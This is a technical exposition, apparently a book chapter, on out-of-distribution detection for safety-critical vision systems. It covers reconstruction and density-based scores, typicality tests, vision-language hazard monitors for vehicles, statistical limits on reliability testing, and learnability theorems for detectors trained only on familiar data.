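A few lines of code can compute some useful properties of a camera image. Brightness is the average pixel value, and saturation is how far the colours are from grey. Edge density is the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply. Entropy measures how evenly the pixels are spread over the possible values. If a fraction $q_i$ of the pixels has the value $i$, the entropy is $-\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$. A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0 bits, and an image that uses 256 grey levels equally often has an entropy of 8 bits.

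The developer sets an accepted range for each property, and the detector rejects an image if any value falls outside its range. The ranges can come from the training images or from the ODD. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can write operating limits in terms of brightness or contrast as well as position or weather. Fog over a runway makes the whole picture a more uniform grey, which tends to reduce saturation, entropy and edges. If each range covers the middle 98% of the training images, one check rejects 2% of familiar images, and four independent checks reject about 8%.

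After an alarm, an engineer can see which limit the image violated. But these properties have little to do with content, and a retinal photograph of an unlisted disease may well have ordinary brightness and edges. Checking each property separately also misses unusual combinations of acceptable values, such as a very bright image with hardly any edges. The checks suit covariate shift from lighting, weather or a failing camera, though they also reject images that the network would have handled correctly.

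### Rebuilding the input

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder $e$ compresses the input into a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder $g$ tries to rebuild the input from it. Training on familiar inputs reduces the rebuilding error, which then serves as the OOD score:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - g(e(x)) \rVert^2$$

An autoencoder uses one network to compress an input into a short code and a second network to reconstruct the input from that code. The score is the reconstruction error, and a high value means the input is unfamiliar. The code is too short to hold every detail, so the two networks have to rely on regularities in the training data, and they should reconstruct inputs without those regularities less accurately.

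Autoencoders often reconstruct inputs far from the training data well, because the regularities they learn can be much broader than that data. Suppose every training input is a pair of equal numbers between 0 and 1, and the code is a single number. The encoder can store the average of the pair, and the decoder can write it twice. This autoencoder reconstructs (0.6, 0.4) as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.02. It reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly, although that pair is far from every training example.

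Image autoencoders can similarly learn edges and smooth patches, which occur in almost any picture. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), Choi, Yoon and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose codes follow a chosen probability distribution, on small pictures of clothing. It rebuilt handwritten digits in high quality, and another VAE trained on CIFAR-10 did the same with house numbers. A shorter code would make unfamiliar images harder to rebuild, but it would also blur the fine detail in familiar ones and so cause false alarms.

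Rebuilding an image has the advantage of showing where it is odd. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* used this to locate the anomalies that had made a liver-outlining model fail. On abdominal CT scans, measuring the rebuilding error with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one set of values must move to match another, worked better than using squared error.

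### Rejecting inputs of low density

A density model estimates $p(x)$, the probability density of the training distribution at an input $x$. The natural rule, proposed in 1994, is to reject an input if $p(x)$ is low, because $p(x)$ seems to measure directly how familiar the input is.

Several kinds of network can estimate a density for images. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A VAE gives an approximate value. A normalizing flow such as Glow learns a reversible function $f$ that turns images into samples $z$ from a standard normal distribution, and calculates

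$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that this rule can fail in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and scored images in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image. A lower score means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and images of house numbers, which the model had never seen, averaged 2.389, so the rule would reject the CIFAR-10 images first. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

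PixelCNN and a VAE failed in the same way, and so did Glow when trained on clothing and shown handwritten digits (2.958 against 1.833). The effect runs in one direction only, since a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. House-number images have smoother textures, which makes each pixel easier to predict from its neighbours. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, repeated the experiment with four training sets and found that the choice of training set had surprisingly little effect on how the model ranked the datasets. The estimated density apparently depends as much on how simple an image is as on how closely it resembles the training data.

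### High density where no samples fall

One explanation is that the rule is wrong in high dimensions. A standard normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions has a density proportional to $e^{-\lVert z\rVert^2/2}$ at a point $z$, so the density peaks at the origin. But each of the 1,000 coordinates has an average square of 1, so the squared length of a sample is about 1,000 and its length is about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. Nearly all samples have lengths between 29.5 and 33.7.

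The density at the origin is $e^{500}$, or about $10^{217}$, times the density at a typical sample, yet samples almost never land near the origin. The probability of a region is its density times its volume, and the shell at a distance of 31.6 from the origin has so much more volume that it holds practically all the probability. Similarly, an evenly grey image might have a higher density than any photograph and still almost never occur.

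Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, start from this observation. A distribution's typical set, the region where its samples actually fall, need not coincide with its region of highest density. A typicality test therefore rejects densities that are too high as well as too low:

$$s(x) = \left|\log p(x) - \hat H\right|$$

Here $\hat H$ is the average log density of held-out familiar inputs, and a high score means the input is unfamiliar. A related test for flows compares the length of $z$ with $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The origin, which is the most familiar point under the simple rule, scores 31.6 on this test.

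This corrects the problem at the origin but not at every point. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample in five dimensions. A similar example is more striking in 1,000 dimensions, where the point (31.6, 0, …, 0) has the right length and passes the test, although its first coordinate is 31.6 standard deviations from its average and all the others are exactly zero.

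### A wrong model instead of a wrong rule

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation because it requires house numbers to have a high density under the distribution behind CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs. They find it more plausible that this distribution would never produce a house number. The true density of a house number would then be zero, so flagging low-density inputs would work perfectly with the true density, and the error would lie in the fitted model.

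They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. If a coin has a 75% chance of landing heads, the most probable sequence of many tosses is all heads, but a typicality test rejects it because typical sequences have about 75% heads. Replacing one typical sequence in the accepted set with all heads keeps the set the same size and slightly raises its total probability, so neither size nor total probability is a reason to prefer the original set.

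A tiny error in the model can reverse the ranking. Suppose the source produces a million different images with equal probability and never produces another 10,000 unfamiliar images. A fitted model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the unfamiliar images, spread evenly. Each familiar image now has a probability of 0.99 in a million and each unfamiliar one has a probability of one in a million, so the rule ranks every unfamiliar image as more familiar than every familiar one. The model still scores very well on the usual measures. Its average log probability on familiar images falls only from −13.82 to −13.83, and 99% of the images it generates are ones the source could produce.

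Standard training does little to prevent such errors. It penalises a model heavily for giving a training image almost no probability, but only slightly for giving a little probability to images unlike the training data. When Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath trained an autoregressive model to lower the density of certain OOD images, its density for familiar images stayed high. The same architecture can therefore produce better models, although finding them this way required examples of the OOD images.

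Their assumption about house numbers is untestable, as they acknowledge, but reasonable for two unrelated datasets. It is less convincing for gradual covariate shift. A collection of clear-weather runway images probably includes some haze, so a slightly foggy image could have come from either source. If the two distributions overlap, no detector can be perfect, even with the exact density.

Another problem, which Le Lan and Dinh (2021) raise in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, is that density depends on how a computer encodes the input. Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. The pictures stayed the same, but their bits per dimension changed by 0.18 to 1.76. That spread is larger than the gap between CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that a density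 of zero stays zero under any encoding. The objection therefore applies to outliers that the source could have produced, and to every fitted model that assigns nonzero density to every input.

Li and colleagues object that a detector needs more than a correct $p(x)$, because the evidence that an input is OOD is the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, and the numerator depends on the outliers. In their one-dimensional example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and outliers follow one around 2, both with a variance of 1. Ranking by the true density of the familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same score, and the AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left gives larger numbers higher outlier scores, and its AUROC is 0.92. With ImageNet features, detection also improved steadily as they made a density model fit the familiar features worse.

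### No score works against every outlier

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove more generally that every score does no better than guessing on some other distribution, even if the score is computed from the exact density of familiar inputs. This is because a score reduces each input to one number, and different inputs can produce the same number.

They illustrate this with points from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, where the density depends only on the distance from the origin. Create outliers by flipping the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. All the outliers now lie in two of the four quadrants, but their distances from the origin have not changed. Any score based on density, including the typicality test, has an AUROC of 0.5. A detector that checks the signs of the coordinates would do better here and fail on some other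 distribution. A comparison between two scores is therefore meaningful only for a stated set of outliers. (Theorems about what a detector can learn from samples are a separate matter.)

### Repairs and what they assume

Most repairs keep the density model and change the score, and each change builds in a guess about the outliers. A likelihood ratio compares the fitted model with a second density $q$:

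$$s(x) = \log p(x) - \log q(x)$$

A high score means the input is familiar. If $q$ is the distribution that the outliers come from, no other test detects more of them at the same rate of false alarms. Since nobody has that distribution, developers use a substitute. Some train $q$ on familiar images with randomly altered pixels, which assumes that the outliers share the background patterns that survive the alteration. Others train it on a large general image collection, which assumes that the outliers look like typical images in that collection.

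The complexity correction takes $q$ from an ordinary image compressor, which needs more bits for more complicated images. Suppose the density model needs 3.5 bits per value for a photograph and 2.4 for a house number, while the compressor needs 5.0 and 3.0. Subtracting the model's bits from the compressor's gives scores of 1.5 and 0.6, so the photograph now ranks as more familiar. The correction works if the outliers had a high density only because they were simple, but it makes no difference for outliers as complicated as the training images.

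Choi and colleagues showed that results can depend heavily on the guess. They trained VAEs on CIFAR-10, used photographs of celebrities' faces as outliers, and varied only the brightness of the faces. A likelihood ratio whose second model had learned from blurred images had an AUROC of 0.941 on very dark faces, 0.458 at normal brightness and 0.004 on very bright ones. When the second model learned from images with random noise instead, the AUROC rose from 0.010 on dark faces to 0.870 on bright ones. A developer who tested either version at only one brightness could have found it effective or far worse than chance, depending on the brightness.

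Their own score estimates how much the model's parameters would change if the test input joined the training set. A single point far from the others can shift a fitted regression line a lot, and an unfamiliar image should likewise change a trained network more than a familiar one. The score's AUROC stayed between 0.774 and 0.976 at every brightness. Dauncey and colleagues use a related score, based on the size of these changes in each layer, and prove that the changes do not depend on how the image is encoded. This score beat the typicality test for most of the models and pairs of datasets they tried. Both scores assume that training has settled, so that familiar images would barely change the parameters.

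In *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019) compare the densities that several models give to the same input. They divide each density by the sum over all models to get weights $w_m$, then compute $1/\sum_m w_m^2$. With five models, the score is 5 if they all agree and close to 1 if one density is much larger than the rest. A high score marks the input as familiar. The score detects outliers only if the models disagree on them. If they all give a simple image the same inflated density, the detector accepts the image.

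Osada and colleagues also use reconstruction error, but they compute it with a flow. A flow is mathematically reversible, but running it forwards and backwards on a computer introduces rounding errors. These errors should be larger where the function is very steep, which the team expects just outside the thin region that holds the training data. To enlarge the difference, they shift $z$ before running the flow backwards, by an amount that grows with the gap between the length of $z$ and the typical length. They assume that outliers lie outside the thin region or have a $z$ of untypical length. The average AUROC on ImageNet images was above 0.95.

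Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are better generators but have not solved the problem. Dauncey and colleagues used the likelihood from one step of the process and found the same misplaced densities in a diffusion model. Li and colleagues tried the training loss of a newer diffusion model, the Diffusion Transformer, as a score, and it also failed. This score relies on the network removing noise less well from unfamiliar images, but much of that task depends on edges and textures that many kinds of image share.

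### Asking a vision-language model

Some dangerous road scenes combine familiar objects in an unfamiliar way, such as a truck carrying traffic lights or a billboard showing a stop sign. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can detect such scenes. The answer depends on the model's general knowledge and the wording of the question, so the model can flag a scene as unusual even if the training set of the car's own network contains many like it.

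*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) compared image features from parts of a scene with those from examples of normal driving. Its best version matched GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on the full test set. However, false alarms often came from patches of vegetation or buildings that were merely uncommon.

The way a question is asked affects how many anomalies a model catches. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) had models describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately before giving a verdict. This raised the share of anomalies caught by about 18.5 percentage points compared with plain questions. They used the method to label driving photographs and trained a small model with 7 billion parameters to answer in one step. It caught 90.8% of anomalies with an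 accuracy of 93.8%, which on a balanced test set implies false alarms on about 3% of normal scenes. People checked the test labels, but a vision-language model drafted them, so anomalies that such models overlook may be missing from the test.

Delay is the other obstacle. On a mobile robot, the system in *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) judged 114 of 125 cases correctly, but took 6.0 seconds on average and 25.2 at worst. A ship monitor in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) checked for hazards every one to two seconds. In a small test with hazards edited into the pictures, it caught every hazard and raised false alarms on about 4% of normal frames.

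Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, cut the time per frame of a 7-billion-parameter model from about 25 seconds to about half a second by storing its weights in 4 bits each and using a faster method of computing attention. They propose running it beside the car's main control system, where it would hand control to a fail-safe system. But compression can make the model worse at detecting hazards. With a different 4-bit format, it caught 47% of damaged roads in still images, with 83% of its alarms correct, but only 10.6% of hazards in video.

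*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, November 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a car responded properly to a scene, rather than whether the scene is odd. The monitor uses the start of a clip to predict what a driver should do, then compares this with the car's actual motion. It should raise an alarm if the car brakes for a stop sign printed on a billboard, but not if the car drives past.

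On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor caught 77.3% of wrong responses and raised false alarms on 12.0% of correct ones. When the same model judged the video directly, it caught 53.6% and raised false alarms on 7.2%. A variant with hand-picked decision times performed about as well overall, but it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions and only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. Its median delay was 46.9 seconds on a data-centre processor, though most clips lasted five seconds.

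## Why unexpected inputs cannot be sampled in advance

How well a detector works depends on which outliers it meets, but not all of them can be collected in advance. Collecting examples of rare failures would take far longer than anyone can wait, and some cases would never turn up. The alternative is to train a detector on familiar data alone. Since 2022, learning theorists have worked out some of the conditions under which this can succeed.

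### How long a clean test has to last

Suppose a system fails on each input with probability $p$, and a test of $n$ independent inputs produces no failure. The chance of such a clean test is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons for any $n$ above 30. If none of $n$ patients had a certain complication, its true rate may still be as high as $3/n$, which is 1% for 300 patients. A group of hospitals could test a retinal model on 3,000 patients, and if it made no dangerous errors, they could say with 95% confidence that its dangerous-error rate is below 0.1%.

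To show a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, an aircraft system has to run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without failing. Running 10,000 copies side by side shortens this to 34 years, but any change to the software restarts the count. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure.

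Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined the usual shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In data from an earlier experiment, the failure rate of one program fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years.

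Another shortcut is to test faster than real time. This helps little with a flight control system, which already processes ten or more inputs per second. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. A neural network can process stored images at that speed, but the test would still need more than 400 million independent images, each with a known correct answer.

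The failure rates of a network and its monitor can be multiplied only if the monitor's misses are independent of how the network goes wrong. In that case, if the network errs on one input in 1,000 and the monitor misses one error in 1,000, the pair fails on one input in a million. Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for three separately written programs that vote on each output, each failing once in a million runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours if the programs failed independently. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

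A feasible test cannot establish independence either. If joint failures occur once in ten million hours, a 100-year test will most likely produce none, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. A detector that uses the network's own features is more closely tied to the network than those programs were to each other. For example, the dogs that resembled cats in Li and colleagues' classifier caused errors in both the classification and the distance score.

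Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

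The 3/n bound is also easy to misuse. Suppose one hazard has caused no failure in 300 trials and another none in 30,000. The bounds are 1% and 0.01%, but the difference reflects only the amount of testing, and the second hazard may be more dangerous. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such bounds can lead to poor decisions later. They recommend combining the data with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what experts already know.

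Priors meant to express ignorance cannot settle what the failure rate is, because different priors give different estimates. After 300 trials without a failure, two standard ones give average failure rates of 0.33% and 0.17%. A surgeon can base a better prior on similar operations, but there is little to base one on for an input that nobody has imagined.

### Estimating how much a sample has missed

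A related question is how often the next input will be of a kind that does not appear in the sample at all. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and also credited to Alan Turing, needs only the number of kinds seen exactly once, $N_1$, and the sample size:

$$\hat m = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

If 200 kinds appear once each in 10,000 images, the next image has a chance of about 2% of being of a new kind. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains why this works. Take one image out of the sample and ask whether its kind still appears among the rest. The answer is no only if the kind occurred once, so 200 of the 10,000 images would have been surprises if they had arrived last. (Strictly, this estimates the missing mass for a sample of 9,999.)

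With 10,000 independent images, the typical error of this estimate is below one percentage point, whatever the kinds are. That is accurate enough to distinguish 2% from 10%, but far too imprecise to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. The estimate also does not describe the missing kinds. The 2% might be one fairly common kind that the sample missed by chance or thousands of very rare ones, and in either case the missing kinds might be harmless or fatal.

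The result depends on what counts as a kind. If engineers sort runway images by airport, there may be 200 airports with a single image. If they sort by airport, weather and time of day, many more combinations will occur only once and the estimate will rise. If a kind is an exact set of pixel values, practically every image is unique and the estimate is 100%. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) gives an example in which two features can each take the values A or B, and the training data contain every combination except B with B. Valentin asks whether that combination should count as OOD even if the model handles it well. The thesis proposes withholding random combinations from training and then testing the model on them. This is possible only for features that someone has already identified.

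Good-Turing also assumes independent samples, but frames from the same video are not independent. Suppose a camera records 10,000 frames from 20 landings, each at a different airport, with 500 frames per landing. No airport appears in exactly one frame, so the estimated chance of a new airport is zero. Counting landings instead of frames gives 20 airports seen once in a sample of 20, so the estimate is 100%, which is far more sensible. In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) study sequences in which each item depends on the one before. They describe the earlier conditions under which Good-Turing works on such data as restrictive, and they develop a different estimator, which still assumes that the process generating the sequence stays the same.

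The process that generates inputs often changes in service. Hodge and colleagues describe a hospital robot that moves from cleaning to delivering medicines, or from working with staff to working with patients. The robot stays in the same building but receives different inputs. They also mention a car that takes a tunnel under a river because the planned bridge is closed. Neither the 3/n rule nor Good-Turing covers such a change, since both describe only the source of the original sample. An attacker can also deliberately choose inputs that were rare or absent when the developers collected their data.

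### Why a case may be missing

The simplest reason is that some inputs are rare. A case that makes up one image in 100,000 has a 9.5% chance of appearing in a random sample of 10,000 images. In a sample of 300,000, the chance rises to 95%, although a few examples may not be enough to learn from. Collecting more data in the same way can be expected to fill only the gaps caused by rarity.

Other cases are too dangerous or expensive to collect. No airline will fly a plane toward an obstructed runway to photograph the approach. Records of normal operation may never include the last seconds before a collision, because pilots and drivers act to avoid collisions. Engineers can simulate or stage these cases if they know which ones they want.

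Some cases cannot be sampled because they do not exist yet, such as scans of a disease that will emerge next year or traffic from an attack family that nobody has written. The Good-Turing estimate of 2% does not include them, because they had no chance of entering the sample. The missing mass is a property of the distribution that produced the data, and a new disease changes that distribution.

Finally, developers may not think of a case even though it already exists and is easy to photograph. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a camera whose angle changes, so that ordinary objects appear in orientations the developers did not expect. Such cases may even be in the training data, but no one will check how the model performs on them if no one has recognised them as a separate kind.

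Expert hazard lists help most with known dangers. A pilot can name bird strikes, glare and an occupied runway even if no dataset includes them. A list can also cover unforeseen cases by describing their effects. For example, "the camera image is partly blocked" covers insects, ice and objects that do not exist yet. But a list contains only what its writers could imagine, and the engineers who write it often share assumptions with those who built the system.

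A written operational design domain (ODD) also narrows the gap between training data and operating conditions, by excluding conditions instead of predicting them. If the ODD allows only daylight, developers need no night images, provided that the system can tell when it is dark. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting bounds on conditions such as rain and wind before training begins, then checking whether the data cover them. Aviation regulators have their own requirements for this coverage. Hodge and colleagues also caution that it is difficult to recognise when a system has left its ODD in complex surroundings, and that people sometimes use systems outside it on purpose.

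Even inside an ODD, there are too many combinations of conditions to sample them all. Ten conditions, each divided into five ranges, have 9.8 million combinations, and 10,000 images can cover at most 0.1% of them. Covering all 1,125 pairs of ranges is realistic, but it leaves out failures that need three conditions at once. The ODD also omits anything that was not defined as a condition, so a landing approach may satisfy every limit on light, distance and angle while there is a deer on the runway.

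Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to specify a detector by its false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for a "robust" one. The false-alarm rate applies to inputs that engineers can sample, but the detection rate applies only to outliers they have named in advance, unless a theorem guarantees it for outliers in general.

### What familiar data alone can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when such a guarantee is possible. In their set-up, a detector in service receives a mixture of familiar inputs and outliers:

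$$D = (1-\pi)\,D_{\text{in}} + \pi\,D_{\text{out}}$$

The share of outliers, $\pi$, is unknown. The learning algorithm $A$ receives a set $S$ of $n$ labelled examples from $D_{\text{in}}$ and none from $D_{\text{out}}$, and must produce a function that assigns each input to a known class or to one extra class, "unknown". The risk $R_\pi$ is the function's average loss on the mixture, counting misclassifications, false alarms and missed outliers.

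The engineer does not know which distributions will occur, so the definition starts from a set of possible pairs $(D_{\text{in}}, D_{\text{out}})$. Detection is learnable for this set if one algorithm satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_\pi(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_\pi(h)\Big] \le \varepsilon(n) \quad \text{for all } \pi \in [0,1]$$

for every pair in the set, with an error $\varepsilon(n)$ that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. $\mathcal{H}$ is the collection of functions the algorithm can choose from, such as all networks of a certain size. The definition does not demand perfection. It asks only that the algorithm approach the best function in $\mathcal{H}$, so errors that every function would make do not count against it.

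Even this modest goal is generally out of reach when familiar inputs and outliers overlap. Suppose 10% of familiar runway images are hazy, and 50% of the outliers look exactly the same as those hazy images. The detector can distinguish all the other images. Now consider two worlds, one in which outliers make up 1% of inputs and one in which they make up half:

| Share of outliers | Error if the detector accepts hazy images | Error if it rejects them |
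|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 25% | 5% |

The detector should accept hazy images in the first world and reject them in the second. The training set contains no outliers, so it is the same in both worlds. Whatever the algorithm does with haze will therefore be far from the best choice in one of them, and more training images would not change this.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable over the set of all possible pairs, for any $\mathcal{H}$ that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. For one known class, they show that a single overlapping pair in the set makes detection unlearnable with ordinary fully connected networks, including detectors that threshold the softmax probability, its temperature-scaled version or the energy. They conjecture that detection is learnable in some overlapping cases with several known classes.

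AUROC does not depend on the share of outliers, but it does depend on which outliers appear, and this causes a similar problem. Suppose half the familiar images have haze and half have glare. If every outlier is hazy, the best ranking treats haze as less familiar than glare, and its AUROC is 0.75. If every outlier has glare instead, the same ranking has an AUROC of 0.25. Giving all the images the same score yields 0.5 in both cases. Again, the familiar data provide no basis for choosing a ranking.

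Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath had shown that every score fails on some outlier distribution, and *GradPCA* (2025) proves a similar result for detectors that only accept or reject inputs. It proposes instead that a detector should flag any input outside the support of the training distribution, the region where familiar inputs can occur, regardless of how probable the outliers are. Engineers want to know whether the model has any basis for its answer, and this goal is closer to that question. It also removes the conflict over haze, because a hazy image counts as familiar if the training source can produce it.

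### Outliers that never overlap with familiar inputs

Detection can also fail when normal inputs and outliers never overlap. Suppose that in one world a sensor's normal readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a detector is trained on 10,000 of them. In a second world, normal readings never fall in a certain stretch one millionth wide, and all the outliers do. A training set from the first world has a 99% chance of containing no reading in that stretch, so it could equally have come from the second. A detector that accepts readings in the stretch would miss every outlier in the second world. Outliers could also lie in any other empty stretch, and a detector that rejected all of these stretches would reject almost every normal reading in the first world.

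Fang and colleagues prove an impossibility result of this kind for functions with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the functions can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size normally have a finite VC dimension. This is enough to guarantee learning in ordinary classification because the training set includes examples of every class. Out-of-distribution detectors are trained without examples of the unexpected inputs, so the guarantee does not hold for them. A similar result holds for AUROC.

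A large enough network can learn to detect outliers under two further assumptions, that the set of possible inputs is finite and that outliers never overlap with familiar inputs. Every digital camera satisfies the first, since it can produce only finitely many images, but that number is huge. Even at the small size used in CIFAR-10, there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images. A detector that accepts only images it has already seen never accepts an outlier, and its false-alarm rate is exactly the missing mass. A real camera almost never takes the same picture twice, so that rate is close to 100%.

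A more useful assumption limits how densely inputs can concentrate, so that a tiny region, such as the stretch one millionth wide, cannot hold many outliers. If $\mathcal{H}$ also contains a function that makes no errors and is not too complex, the error falls almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. When only finitely many training distributions are possible, Fang and colleagues find that detection can be learned if and only if, for each distribution, a single function can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error both on familiar inputs and on every permitted kind of outlier. No such function exists in the haze example, because accepting haze is best for familiar images and rejecting it is best for outliers.

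Fang and colleagues regard their positive results as support for the softmax, ODIN and energy scores, but the support is limited because the theorems show only that some algorithm could find a suitable network with such a score. Developers normally train a network only to separate the known classes and compute the score afterwards. Fang and colleagues consider it an open question when detection is feasible for near OOD inputs.

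### Sampling until the algorithm stops

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find this theory too pessimistic, given how well detectors do on many benchmarks. They relax the requirement of uniform learnability, which is that the engineer can state in advance how many samples will be enough for every pair of distributions in the set. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm keeps drawing familiar samples and itself determines when to stop. It always stops eventually, but nobody can say beforehand how long it will take. In their main results below, "impossible" means that no algorithm works for every pair that satisfies the assumption.

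| Assumption | Sample size fixed in advance | Sampling until the algorithm stops |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs and outliers do not overlap | impossible | impossible |
| A gap wider than a known distance $\tau$ separates them | possible if the familiar region has a known maximum width | possible |
| No overlap, and the density of one group changes at a limited rate | possible if the familiar region has a known maximum width | possible |
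| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | impossible in two or more dimensions | impossible in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex region, and familiar inputs spread out with a density | impossible in two or more dimensions | possible |

The first row is a stronger negative result than Fang and colleagues' because it holds even when the detector may use any function. It also disproves a conjecture from their earlier work. If outliers make up a share $\pi$ of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below $\pi(1-\pi)$. When $\pi$ is 10%, this bound is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a detector that accepts every input.

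If familiar inputs form a convex region, every point on a straight line between two of them is also familiar. This may be a reasonable assumption for a few physical measurements, such as speed and altitude, but it is a poor one for images. The average of two runway photographs is a double exposure, which no working camera on the aircraft would produce.

The second row of the table is the easiest to turn into a detector. Since no outlier lies within $\tau$ of a familiar input, the detector can accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. For example, if a sensor's normal readings lie between 0 and 10, and every outlier differs from every possible normal reading by more than 0.5, then a training reading of 3.1 lets the detector accept everything from 2.6 to 3.6. The detector never accepts an outlier, and its only errors are false alarms where the training readings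 are sparse.

To see how many readings are enough, divide the range into 20 cells of width 0.5. One training reading anywhere in a cell makes the detector accept the whole cell, so a false alarm can occur only in a cell without any. A cell that holds a share $q$ of normal readings stays empty with probability $(1-q)^n$, and its expected contribution to the false-alarm rate is at most $q(1-q)^n$. This is never larger than $1/(en)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. With 1,000 readings, the expected false-alarm rate is therefore at most

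$$\frac{20}{2.718 \times 1000} \approx 0.7\%$$

however unevenly the readings fall. The calculation needed the width of the range. If normal readings might extend to 100 or to a million, the engineer cannot fix the number of samples in advance, but can still keep sampling and check progress on fresh readings. If 3,000 fresh normal readings in a row cause no alarm, the 3/n rule puts the false-alarm rate below 0.1%. (Checking repeatedly requires a stricter level of confidence each time, since one of many attempts may succeed by luck.)

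A distance-based detector is therefore justified under a clear assumption, and its false-alarm rate can be measured without any outliers. The other half of the guarantee depends entirely on $\tau$, and the training data contain no information about $\tau$. If a real fault produces a reading only 0.3 away from a normal one, the detector may accept it every time. A smaller $\tau$ is safer but needs more data, because halving $\tau$ doubles the number of cells for one sensor and multiplies it by 1,024 for ten sensors.

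The same argument with ten sensors and the original $\tau$ already requires about $10^{18}$ cells. Real data may occupy only a small fraction of them, so this worst case is a poor guide to how a detector will perform in practice, but it means the theorem gives no usable sample size for images. Measuring distance between a network's features does not avoid the problem, because two very different images can have nearly the same features, and the detector then cannot separate them by distance.

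Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that analysing average cases instead of the worst case might bring theory closer to practice, since nobody chooses benchmark outliers to defeat a particular detector. This argument is reasonable for weather and camera faults but weaker for cyber-security, where attackers choose their inputs to get past the detector.

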